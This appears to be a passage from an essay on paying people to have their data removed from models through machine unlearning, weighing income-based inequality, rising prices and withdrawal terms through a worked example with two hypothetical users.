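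The other common worry is that poorer people will sell their data while richer people keep their privacy. People with lower incomes asked for less in both experiments where researchers bought Facebook data, although Prince and Wallsten's surveys found no consistent difference by income.

The unlearning models have this problem too, because they measure λ in units of money, so it reflects how much a person needs money as well as how much she minds her data being in the model. Suppose Omar and Nina mind equally, but each unit of money is worth twice as much to him. If her λ is 12, his is 6. At a price of 2 per item, she takes back five items and he takes back two. This outcome is efficient under the combined score, which gives his privacy half the weight of hers.

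People like Omar then receive the least under a rising price, because they sell in the early rounds. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such users get smaller payoffs. They measure fairness with an index that equals 1 when everyone gains the same amount, and their scheme scores about 0.78. The version with personal prices scores about the same, so most of the inequality comes from differences between the users.

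One reply is that refusing to pay would not protect Omar. Few people use a free right to deletion, so without a payment the firm would probably keep his data and give him nothing. A low cap on the payment, like the one Berke and colleagues used, would put less pressure on him but would give very little to people who would have sold anyway. Offering everyone one price would avoid unequal pay but give up the fifth of the data that a rising price would have added.

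It does not deal with the pressure. Omar may accept in a month when he is short of money and regret it later, so he most needs to be able to change his mind. Under Ding and colleagues' contracts, anyone who leaves must return the whole reward. Nina could probably do that, but Omar may already have spent his on rent. If he could leave and keep what he had already received, the firm would risk him taking the money and withdrawing the next day. It could limit that risk by paying monthly and stopping when he leaves.
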